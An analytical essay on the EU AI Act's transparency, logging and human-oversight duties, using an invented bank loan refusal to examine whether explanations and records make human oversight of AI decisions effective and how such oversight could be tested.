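# Transparency and traceability requirements for AI systems: what research is needed for user-centred oversight

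## What the rules require and what they assume

Transparency and traceability requirements for AI systems oblige organisations to give people usable information about a system and to keep records of what it did. Lawmakers usually also require that a person oversee the system and be able to overrule or stop it. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets out all three requirements in detail. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, with duties that start on different dates, and most of the demanding ones apply only to high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it has a safety role in certain regulated products or if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers recruitment, education and automated assessment of creditworthiness (Secure Privacy, *EU AI Act Article 26 Deployer Obligations*).

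The combination assumes that the first two requirements make the third possible. Someone who can see why a system produced an output is expected to recognise when it is wrong and correct it. If that fails, the records should let someone else discover the error later. This expectation is reasonable, but it depends on factual claims about software, human judgement and how offices work, any of which could be false.

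### A loan application

In an invented example, a bank buys an AI system that recommends whether to accept or refuse each personal loan application. In EU law, the software firm that developed the system and put it on the market is the provider, and the bank that uses it is the deployer. A loan officer reads each recommendation and confirms or overrides it. She is the overseer, the person the bank has assigned to monitor the system and intervene when needed. The applicant is the affected person.

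The system recommends refusing a man who has asked for €12,000. The officer's screen shows the recommendation and two reasons, existing debt and a short time in his present job. The recommendation is wrong because the system used an out-of-date credit file, and the man repaid the debt in the spring. If the officer confirms the recommendation, the man will be refused and may complain. Months later, an auditor from the bank or a public authority may try to find out how the decision was made.

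Four terms describe what these people need. Transparency means making information about an AI system and its outputs available, in a usable form, to the people who need it. Traceability is the ability to follow an output back through records of the inputs, model version, processing steps and human actions. An explanation is an account, given to a person, of why the system produced a particular output. Human oversight is deliberate monitoring of the system by people who can intervene to reduce harm.

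A system can easily have one of these without the others. If the software firm publishes its model in full but the bank keeps no record of which version ran that morning, or of the credit file the system read, nobody can trace this refusal back to its causes, however well they know the model. In the reverse case, the bank stores every input, the exact version, the time to the millisecond and the officer's click, so an engineer can rerun the case and get the same refusal. But if the model combines several hundred inputs through millions of numerical weights, the officer still can't learn from the rerun why the system produced that result.

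The two reasons on her screen are an explanation whether or not they are true. A second program may have generated them afterwards by guessing at what the first one did. An explanation's faithfulness is the extent to which it reports what determined the output, and a reader cannot judge that from the wording. Oversight also requires the power to intervene, which an officer lacks if her screen shows a perfect explanation but has no override button.

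### Five articles of the AI Act

Articles 12, 13 and 14 of the Act govern how the provider builds the system and what the provider supplies with it. Articles 19 and 26 govern what the provider and the deployer do afterwards.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. These records, called logs, are time-stamped lists of events. They must capture events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, to the provider's monitoring of the system once it is on the market, and to the deployer's monitoring of it in use. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition at a distance. Their logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that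 led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result.

The rules set no such minimum for a loan system. As worded, they require the log to include the officer's decision to confirm or override only if that decision counts as relevant to one of the three purposes, and reconstructing one applicant's refusal is not among them. One could argue that the log must include the decision anyway, because the article refers to a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", and the intended purpose here is to recommend decisions about individuals. The argument seems good, but a bank would have to win it, since the article gives no explicit answer. What an audit trail should contain is also a research question.

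*Article 13* covers the information that providers must give deployers. A high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also supply concise, complete, correct and clear instructions for use that cover, among other things, the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm, and the measures for human oversight. This information goes to the deployer, in this case the bank, and how much of it reaches the officer depends on the bank. It is not addressed to the applicant, whose right to an explanation is set out elsewhere in the Act.

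Article 13 also does not require an explanation for each output. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". The Article requires systems to be "sufficiently" transparent without saying how to measure this. The same wording applies whether a provider's model is a one-page table of points or a large neural network, and the Act does not settle how interpretable the neural network must be.

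Article 14 is the one that the others serve. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system, or identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or both. Either way, the people who do the overseeing must be "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things. In the loan case the officer must be able

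- to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation in place of one's own checking;
- to interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
- to decide not to use the system in a given case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
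- to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Most of the uncertainty is about the word "enabled". A provider could enable the officer in every listed respect, with clear displays, a warning about automation bias and a working override button, and she might still confirm nearly everything. The second item is especially weak because it requires only that she remain aware of a bias, and people can be aware of a bias and still have it. Article 14 doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer should catch or a minimum time per case, and how to test whether oversight is "effective" is a separate question. The article's only numerical requirement is for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately verify an identification before a deployer acts on it, whereas one officer is enough for a loan. The two-person rule does not apply in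 policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers it disproportionate.

Under Article 14(2), human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks, in particular those that "persist despite the application of other requirements". The officer's oversight therefore comes last, after the provider has tested the system, checked its training data and managed the risks it knew about. If those steps work, the errors left for her to catch will tend to be ones that careful engineers did not foresee, and there is little reason to think these will be easy to spot.

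Article 26 requires the bank to use the system according to the instructions and to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted from Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*). It also preserves the bank's freedom to organise its own resources and activities. As far as these provisions go, the bank can therefore decide whether the officer has twenty minutes or ninety seconds for an application, subject to how "necessary support" is interpreted. The bank must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, although, as a financial institution, it can meet the general monitoring duty by complying with the internal-governance rules of financial law.

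Both organisations must keep logs. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the automatic logs that are "under their control", as quoted in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep them for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that banks keep their logs with the documentation that EU financial-services law already requires. If the loan system runs on the software firm's servers, the firm may well hold the technical record while the bank holds the record of the officer's click. Neither article specifies who must be able to combine the two.

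Compliance with the log duty can become a formality. Klarvo's *Article 26 Checklist*, a compliance vendor's guide, lists a retention policy and a system configuration as the evidence needed. A bank could produce both without anyone having tried to reconstruct a single refusal from the logs.

### Dates and missing standards

None of these five articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July 2026 and has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for Annex III uses, which include the loan system, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The amendment did not rewrite Articles 12, 13, 14, 19 or 26, so the officer and the auditor may expect the same as in 2024, but later.

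The delay also lets more systems avoid the Act, which may matter more than the extra sixteen months. High-risk systems on the market before the new date fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals, once one unit has been lawfully marketed, this exemption extends to every later unit of the same type and model. A loan system that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore run for years at many banks with no duty under the Act to keep logs or support an overseer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private banks' systems have no such deadline.

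The amendment also weakened a duty that already applies. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now "take measures to support" it, and need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes this as a move from a duty of result to a duty of effort. Overseers of high-risk systems will still need the "necessary competence" required by Article 26, but of the two articles, only Article 4 binds the bank before December 2027.

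The recitals give several reasons for the postponement, including late guidance, the slow establishment of national authorities, and technical standards that were not ready. The Act leaves much of its detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Official Journal of the EU lists a standard, systems that conform to it are presumed to comply. Ideally, these standards would specify what a word like "sufficiently" means.

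The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline for standards that the Commission had requested in May 2023. The Commission renewed the request in mid-2025. The briefing gives the new deadline as August 2025, but slides from the files of the Council of the EU give August 2026, which is more plausible for a request made in June 2025. In October 2025, the technical boards adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures to make the standards available by the end of 2026. The measures include a small drafting group to finish the six most delayed drafts.

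So far there is one harmonised standard. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of EN 18286, which covers quality management systems for organisations that provide AI systems. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The European Parliament briefing describes the rest as still under development that month. A quality management system is a set of procedures within the provider's organisation. EN 18286 may be useful to a software firm, but it does not specify what a loan log should contain or how to tell whether an officer can interpret a score. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the drafting of standards more open, according to the European Ombudsman's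 *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks that the amendment merely gave the EU more time. She objects that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". She is right that the five articles did not change in substance, but the looser literacy duty and the longer window for existing systems are more than cosmetic. Nobody yet knows exactly what the Act requires of high-risk systems, which is a problem whether or not the requirements are excessive.

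Outside the EU, South Korea and the United States have taken different approaches to similar requirements. South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024 with effect from 22 January 2026, requires operators of "high-impact" AI, which includes loan screening, to plan how they will explain results, to provide for human supervision and to keep documentation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published an AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 that treats transparency and explainability as characteristics of trustworthy AI, but following it is voluntary. Under Regulation B, a US credit rule that is decades older, a lender that refuses an application must be ready to give the specific reasons, whether or not it used AI.

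### The assumption in six premises

The AI Act never states that explanations and records make oversight work, but its articles make sense together only if something like the following six premises hold. The first five apply in sequence while the officer handles the application, so moderate losses at each step add up quickly. Suppose that at each of five steps, four out of five of the wrong recommendations that reach it stay on course for correction, independently of the other steps. The officer then corrects 0.8⁵, or about a third, of them. The numbers are invented and real steps are unlikely to be independent, but the overall result can be poor even when every step works fairly well. The officer might also catch the error without the explanation, for example by phoning the applicant, which would be good oversight but not a result of the system's transparency.

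1. The explanation is faithful. The screen gives existing debt as a reason, and debt really is what tipped the system towards refusal. If the true cause was the applicant's postcode, the officer will spend her time checking the wrong thing.

2. The person understands it. The officer takes "existing debt" to mean what the system computed, which could be the total owed, the monthly payments, or either of these relative to income.

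3. Understanding helps the person tell wrong outputs from right ones. Once she knows that debt weighed heavily, she looks up whether the man still owes it. The premise fails if sensible-sounding reasons only make her trust the system more, and it also fails if they make her doubt refusals that were correct.

4. The person can and will intervene. She has the override button, and also the time and the authority to use it, and a manager who does not hold each override against her.

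5. Intervening reduces harm. Her overrides correct more bad recommendations than they spoil good ones. An officer who overrides out of sympathy may hand people loans that they cannot repay.

6. Records let others check afterwards. If she confirms the refusal after all, the auditor can recover the outdated credit file, the model version and her confirmation, and can establish from them that the bank refused a man over a debt he had already paid.

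## When human oversight is meaningful

Explanations and records are useful to the extent that they help someone oversee a system well. The AI Act does not define effective oversight. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose a definition that later researchers have built on. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

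- Causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button, or an override that the back office ignores by default, is only a "pseudo-option".
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it.
- Self-control: she can choose any available course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
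- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests suitable weight. A hiring manager who must both prevent unfairness and invite only the strongest candidates may have trouble here.

The first three conditions together are a common philosophical account of moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues summarise their definition as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this account, an overseer who lacks the power or knowledge to prevent an error is not morally responsible for it.

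The four conditions don't specify how much an overseer, such as the loan officer, must know in a given setting to have epistemic access. If she must know that a particular refusal is wrong, meeting the conditions more or less guarantees success, but they don't help her find out whether the refusal is wrong. If she needs to know less than that, she can meet all four and still miss the error. Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness by arguing that a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. The conditions are therefore more useful for diagnosing why an arrangement fails than for proving that one works.

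These conditions also reveal gaps in Article 14. Its provisions on overriding and stopping a system correspond to causal power and self-control, and those on understanding and interpretation correspond to epistemic access, but fitting intentions have almost no counterpart. Sterz and colleagues also point out that the article's list of what overseers must be able to do covers the system's output but not its input. In the loan case, the error is in the input. An officer could interpret the refusal correctly and still miss the error because her screen doesn't show the date of the credit file.

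### Two officers who cannot do the job

Suppose the officer understands everything about the refusal, including the outdated file, but the bank does not let her override it. She has no causal power, so by this definition she is neither effective nor responsible. She would have some power if she could send the file to a colleague who had the authority to change the decision and acted on it. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment that suggests power and knowledge are hard to separate in practice. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one. These results describe what participants felt, not what they knew, but an officer who can't change anything may well stop trying to find out why an application was refused.

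Now suppose that she may override but has ten seconds per file. Sterz and colleagues count even split-second decisions as self-controlled, so she mainly lacks knowledge. She has time to read two reasons and press a button, but not to open the credit file. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops with a similar time limit. Experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check 82 student answers that an AI system had graded, or just under 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops collected experiences and interface ideas but didn't measure detection rates, so they don't show how many errors people miss at that speed.

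An older standard, "meaningful human control", applies to the whole arrangement instead of the overseer. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) explains that such control is supposed to avoid responsibility gaps, situations in which no moral agent is responsible for what a system does. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) gives two conditions for it. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its environment. The tracing condition requires that outcomes always be traceable to at least one human along the chain of design and operation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that this person must have understood the system's behaviour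 and been able to influence it.

Tracking fails for both officers for the same reason. The bank cares about debt because people with large debts are less likely to repay a new loan. The bank's reason stopped applying to this applicant when he repaid his debt in the spring, but the software and staff still refused him. A system that rejected any credit file more than a month old would track the bank's reason better than either officer, even without human review.

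In both cases, tracing may well lead not to the officer but to the manager who decided to forbid overrides or to allow ten seconds per file, and who could have foreseen the result. However, the bank's log contains the officer's click and probably not the manager's decision. Tracing in this sense therefore differs from traceability, since a bank could keep flawless records that lead to the wrong person.

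The four conditions are easier to use than tracking for judging explanations. An explanation can contribute to epistemic access, but it cannot make up for a missing override or a bad incentive. Tracking is harder to assess because someone has to decide which of the bank's reasons count when profit and fair treatment conflict. However, the four conditions might encourage the inference that a system is well controlled if its officer is well equipped, and tracking rules that inference out.

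### Oversight beyond the individual file

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity, often spread across an organisation, in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. The aim is to sufficiently reduce the risks of using the system, and the measure of effectiveness is the "reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms". By this measure, an officer with excellent training and a working override button is ineffective if just as many applicants come to harm as before.

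They distinguish at least three layers. In the real-time layer, someone monitors individual outputs and can change them before they do harm, as the loan officer does. In the systemic layer, people review many outputs together and repair the system or the way the organisation uses it. A bank analyst might notice that an unusual number of overridden refusals relied on data from one credit bureau, and have the data feed fixed. In the compliance layer, someone enforces legal and contractual duties. The systemic and compliance layers differ mostly in the grounds for acting, and the boundary between them is a little blurred because both can end with retraining the model in the hospital examples that Gaube and colleagues give.

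The layers are roles, so one person can fill several, but dividing them among people has risks. When Gaube and colleagues used their framework to document a hiring system, they found two designated overseers, each of whom might have left a problem to the other. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) describes a 2020 White Paper in which the European Commission already took a wide view of human oversight, one that included review after a decision and operating limits built in at the design stage.

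The systemic layer is better placed to catch an error like the outdated credit file. The officer sees one refusal that looks like any other, whereas the analyst can see that hundreds of files stopped updating on the same day. But the analyst depends on logs that record the date of each file, and on officers who report what they find.

### Counting what the officer adds

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory is a branch of psychology about how well people pick out a signal, such as a blip on a radar screen, from background noise. For the loan officer, the signal is a wrong recommendation. To detect it, she must have cues that the recommendation is wrong, notice them, and interpret them correctly. Overriding a wrong recommendation counts as a hit, and overriding a right one counts as a false alarm.

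Suppose the system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. Each application has one right answer, so overriding a wrong recommendation corrects it and overriding a right one makes it wrong. If the officer overrides 60% of the wrong recommendations and 4% of the right ones, she corrects 30 errors and introduces 38. That leaves 942 correct decisions, compared with 950 if there were no officer.

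In general, let e be the system's error rate, H the officer's hit rate and F her false-alarm rate. Out of every N recommendations she corrects H × e × N and spoils F × (1 − e) × N, so she improves accuracy only if

H × e > F × (1 − e)

Dividing both sides by F × e gives H / F > (1 − e) / e. With an error rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 19, so the officer must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. This officer is only 15 times as likely. Although the officer catches most of the errors, right recommendations are so much more common that the officer overrides more of them than wrong ones.

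The condition also gets harder to meet as the system improves. If the officer's two rates stay the same, she breaks even when the system is wrong 6.25% of the time. She adds 24 correct decisions per thousand when it is wrong 10% of the time, and loses about 34 per thousand when it is wrong 1% of the time.

Researchers often use a measure called d′ ("d-prime") to summarise how well someone tells signal from noise. It equals z(H) − z(F), where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of zero means that the officer can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones at all. The table compares her with two other possible officers.

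| Officer | Wrong ones corrected | Right ones spoiled | Correct decisions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 950 | – |
| Overrides 60% of wrong, 4% of right | 30 | 38 | 942 | 2.00 |
| Overrides 60% of wrong, 3% of right | 30 | 28.5 | 951.5 | 2.13 |
| Overrides 70% of wrong, 4% of right | 35 | 38 | 947 | 2.28 |

The officer who overrides 70% of wrong recommendations and 4% of right ones discriminates best, but her decisions are less accurate than those of the officer with rates of 60% and 3%, and less accurate than decisions made without an officer. She overrides more often, 73 times in a thousand against about 58. In the standard model, each officer overrides when her suspicion exceeds a threshold, and d′ does not depend on where she sets it. If the first officer (d′ = 2.28) raised her threshold, she could override about 44% of the wrong recommendations and less than 1% of the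 right ones, for roughly 965 correct decisions in a thousand. The second officer (d′ = 2.13) could reach at most about 962.

So a study showing that an explanation raised people's hit rate, or even their d′, has not yet shown that it improved their decisions. That requires the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the system's error rate in actual use. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish detecting errors from synergy, in which people also leave correct outputs alone and the combination may outperform either alone. All three officers in the table detect errors, but only the one with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 3% improves on the system alone.

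Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but some usually do more harm than others. If leaving a wrong recommendation in place does twice as much harm as spoiling a right one, each correction counts double. The officer who corrects 60% of wrong recommendations and spoils 4% of right ones, and so lowered accuracy, now prevents 60 units of harm and causes 38. The officer with 70% and 4% comes out slightly ahead of the others, with a net gain of 32, compared with 31.5 for the officer with 60% and 3%. If spoiling a right recommendation is twice as harmful instead, all three officers do more harm than good. Someone has to choose these weights, and the bank, which loses money on bad loans, may choose differently from an applicant who needs €12,000.

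### Oversight as an excuse

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that such policies can do harm. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, though none of them defines it precisely. He concludes from the research that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. London police officers, for instance, judged face-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In several parts of the US, judges often overrode a risk-assessment tool's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green also cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust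 in wrong outputs.

Green argues that requiring oversight that does not work makes flawed systems seem acceptable. His best example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, when sentencing. The court doubted the tool's accuracy and fairness, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with these problems. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score that is not allowed to change any sentence cannot improve sentencing, so there is no reason to use it.

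Green would keep human overseers but require an agency that wants to use an algorithm to justify that use in writing, with evidence that people can oversee this system in this setting. The evidence would come from experiments, first with laypeople and then with the practitioners who would oversee the system. The agency would then need approval from the public or an elected body.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed and that it would be a mistake to dismiss oversight before working out what makes it effective. Green himself acknowledges that staff who screened calls about child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's erroneous scores, and he leaves open how far better design could improve oversight. The two sides disagree mainly about what to assume until more is known. On that question the arithmetic supports Green, since an officer who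 catches 60% of errors may still be making things worse. His procedure would need changes for a private bank, which has no elected council to approve its software. He also thinks that some uses, such as face recognition by the police, would remain unjust even with perfect overseers, an objection that no test of overseers could answer.

Human operators can also be blamed for failures over which they had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator nearest to a failure absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system. One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The control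 room had no direct indicator of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filter whose clogging set off the accident. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

One reply is that the operators did make mistakes, and Elish agrees that these made the accident worse. An overseer who expects to answer for her decisions may also pay closer attention. However, Sterz and colleagues point out that if she has to file a report on every override, she may stop making overrides that she can't easily justify. On their account, an overseer who lacks the necessary knowledge or power is not morally responsible, but whoever set the conditions may be. They warn against treating this as a legal definition, and employers don't have to apply it. After Detroit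 police wrongly arrested a man on the basis of a face-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although, according to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

### Testing for compliance with Article 14

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check whether an organisation complies. The first is for an auditor to use a checklist to find out whether the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. This takes little effort, but the officer with ten seconds per file could pass on every item. The second is to observe overseers at work and measure whether they detect errors and override correctly. That requires specialists and often several studies, the results may not apply to another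 workplace, and it is unclear how often to repeat the test when the software or staff change. Langer and colleagues warn that, without concrete standards, an organisation could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one.

Automation bias is especially difficult to prove. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that a single decision will rarely show it. The officer who confirmed the wrong refusal may have trusted the system blindly, or checked carefully and missed the date. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could check the log's time stamps for signs of inattention. A gap of four seconds between opening a file and confirming a refusal is good evidence that nobody checked the debt, but a longer gap doesn't show that somebody did, because the officer may have spent four minutes on something else.

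The division of duties makes enforcement harder still. The provider must enable awareness of automation bias and controls the interface and instructions, but the bank controls workload and staffing, which also affect the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that the bank's duties under Article 26 include raising awareness, but the Act does not explicitly require this. They also argue that a provider cannot comply just by telling overseers that the bias exists, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

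A provider that takes the duty seriously could overcorrect. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias can lead people to discount correct outputs too, and that providers may have an incentive to encourage this under the wording of Article 14, while deployers and affected people bear the consequences. In the loan example, suppose a warning raised the share of incorrect outputs an officer overrides from 60% to 70%, and the share of correct outputs overridden from 3% to 4%. This would look like progress against automation bias but would result in 4.5 fewer correct decisions per thousand.

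Any test also requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. People may disagree about which ones were unfair. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's. If the tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the promise, though selecting one more woman would have kept it. The employer might still reasonably consider the process fair, and EU discrimination law does not simply adopt the provider's threshold. In lending, there is also no way to find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Factual errors are easier to use in a test, since a document can prove that the man's debt was gone.

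A valid test for the bank would therefore use its own officers, with their normal caseload and deadlines, and include wrong recommendations whose correct answers are on file. The bank would count false alarms as well as hits, compare the results with the system's results alone, and decide in advance how much weight to give each kind of harm. The test would also have to be large. If the files are independent, testing the officer who overrides 60% of the wrong recommendations and 4% of the right ones on 1,000 files would put her effect between 22 fewer correct decisions and 6 more, with 95% confidence, which is too wide a range to show whether she helps. Ten thousand files would show that she does harm, but confirming the tiny benefit of the officer who overrides 60% of the wrong recommendations and 3% of the right ones would take nearly 70,000.

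Planting more errors would reduce the number of files needed, but an officer who finds something wrong in every third file will probably become more suspicious than usual. Langer and colleagues suggest that oversight requirements may have to draw on meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. A bank could rely on one only if the officers in those studies worked with files, deadlines and error rates much like its own.

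## Who needs to know what

How many errors an officer catches depends partly on what the bank shows her, but the same screen would not suit everyone else in the case. Whether a system is transparent depends on who is using the information and for what task. The software firm's engineers can look for faults in the model's weights, which don't help the officer. The two reasons on her screen may be enough for her but nearly useless to the engineers.

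| Person | Question | Information that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Is this recommendation wrong? | The data the system used, with dates; its main reasons; the kinds of case it often gets wrong |
| Applicant | Did the bank refuse me because of something false or unfair, and what can I do? | Which of his data counted, what would have changed the result, how to object |
| Bank's risk team | Is the system getting worse, or worse for some customers? | Error and override rates over time, by customer group and data source |
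| Auditor | How did the bank reach this decision, and did it follow the rules? | The stored inputs, model version and officer's actions; the provider's tests and instructions |
| Developer | What causes this kind of mistake, and how can we fix it? | Code, training data, intermediate values, a set of failed cases |

The outdated credit file matters to all of them, but each needs different information about it. The officer needs to see one date next to the debt while she is deciding, and the risk team needs the ages of thousands of files. The auditor needs proof of which file the system read that morning, even if the credit bureau has corrected it since, and the developer needs to know why the system accepted an old file without a warning. The applicant knows he repaid the debt, so he doesn't need the date, only to learn that the bank thinks the debt is unpaid.

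### Asking users, designers and the literature

The table is guesswork about an invented bank. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM to find out what users of real products ask. They first listed the existing methods for explaining a model and worked out which questions each could answer: how the system works overall, why it produced this output, why not another one, what would happen if the input changed, which change would produce a different output, and which changes would make no difference. They added questions about the system's training data, output and performance to make a "question bank" with nine categories.

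In interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, the designers recalled what users of their product asked, then went through the categories on cards. The interviews produced 170 user questions, 124 of which fell into the nine categories. Liao and colleagues set aside 22 of the other 46 as too specific to one product and sorted the remaining 24 into five new forms. The fact that 124 questions fit the categories does not show that existing tools answer them well.

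The designers' accounts of why users ask are more useful than the counts. One designer worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. Its users need to know the cause of a delay to choose what to do next, because they can do nothing about the weather but may be able to fix a small problem with a phone call. Users asked about training data and the meaning of outputs mostly when they were starting to use a system. A designer of a medical product reported that doctors cared most about not having their workflow disrupted.

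Much of this is informed speculation, though, because the designers were speaking for users and only 37.5% of the products explained individual decisions. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) later proposed a design process that bases the choice of explanation method on users' questions, and demonstrated it on a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

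*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) draws on more than 100 publications to list 29 aims that explanations are supposed to serve, and matches them to five groups: users (such as loan officers), developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. Users want a usable system that they can trust to the right degree, developers want to find bugs, and regulators want to establish who is accountable. Most of the publications assert that explanations serve these aims without testing whether they do. Where a publication named no group, Langer and colleagues mostly used common sense to choose one.

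Apart from security, which is listed for everyone, affected people have only three aims in this list: fairness, morality and informed consent. None of the three publications on informed consent has an empirical test. The list is only meant to be illustrative, but contesting a decision is a striking omission because it is the main purpose of an applicant's explanation under EU law.

In their 2025 workshops on AI grading, Faas and colleagues asked overseers what they needed. The 12 participants, six computer science students and six psychology researchers, all had grading experience and worked in four groups. After the 20-minute checking task, each group identified what had been missing, and in a second session it drew an interface on paper. The groups wanted a clear idea of their role, an understanding of what the AI system can do and how it decides, a meaningful contribution to make, and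 contact with colleagues and with the system.

Only one of these is about explanation, and even there the participants often wanted to know where to look. They asked for confidence scores so they could start with the answers that scored lowest. They also sometimes wanted less information. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each test to keep themselves from re-grading everything. A loan officer couldn't use that design because she has to decide every application.

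Participants also approached the task differently. One checked answers with full marks for undeserved points and felt bad about taking them away. Another in the same group looked for students the system had wrongly failed. They needed different lists of cases, although they had the same job title and instructions. A bank that wants to know what its officers need would first have to tell them which errors matter most.

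### The applicant's right to an explanation

An applicant's rights come mainly from two EU laws. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a bank relies on contract or consent, the applicant can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to a copy of their data and, for automated decisions of this kind, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

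Article 22 of the GDPR may still cover a loan decision when an officer confirms each recommendation. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. That case concerned a credit agency that supplied scores to lenders, and a bank running its own system could argue that its case is different. If the reasoning carries over, the applicant has stronger rights under the GDPR when the officer has less say in the decision.

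Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions in which people play a larger part. When a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, the affected person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms his health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide this right, so it fills gaps in the GDPR. Article 86 doesn't clearly require the deployer to explain how the model reached its output. The bank might satisfy it by telling the man that the system recommended refusal because of debt and a short time in his job, and that an officer agreed.

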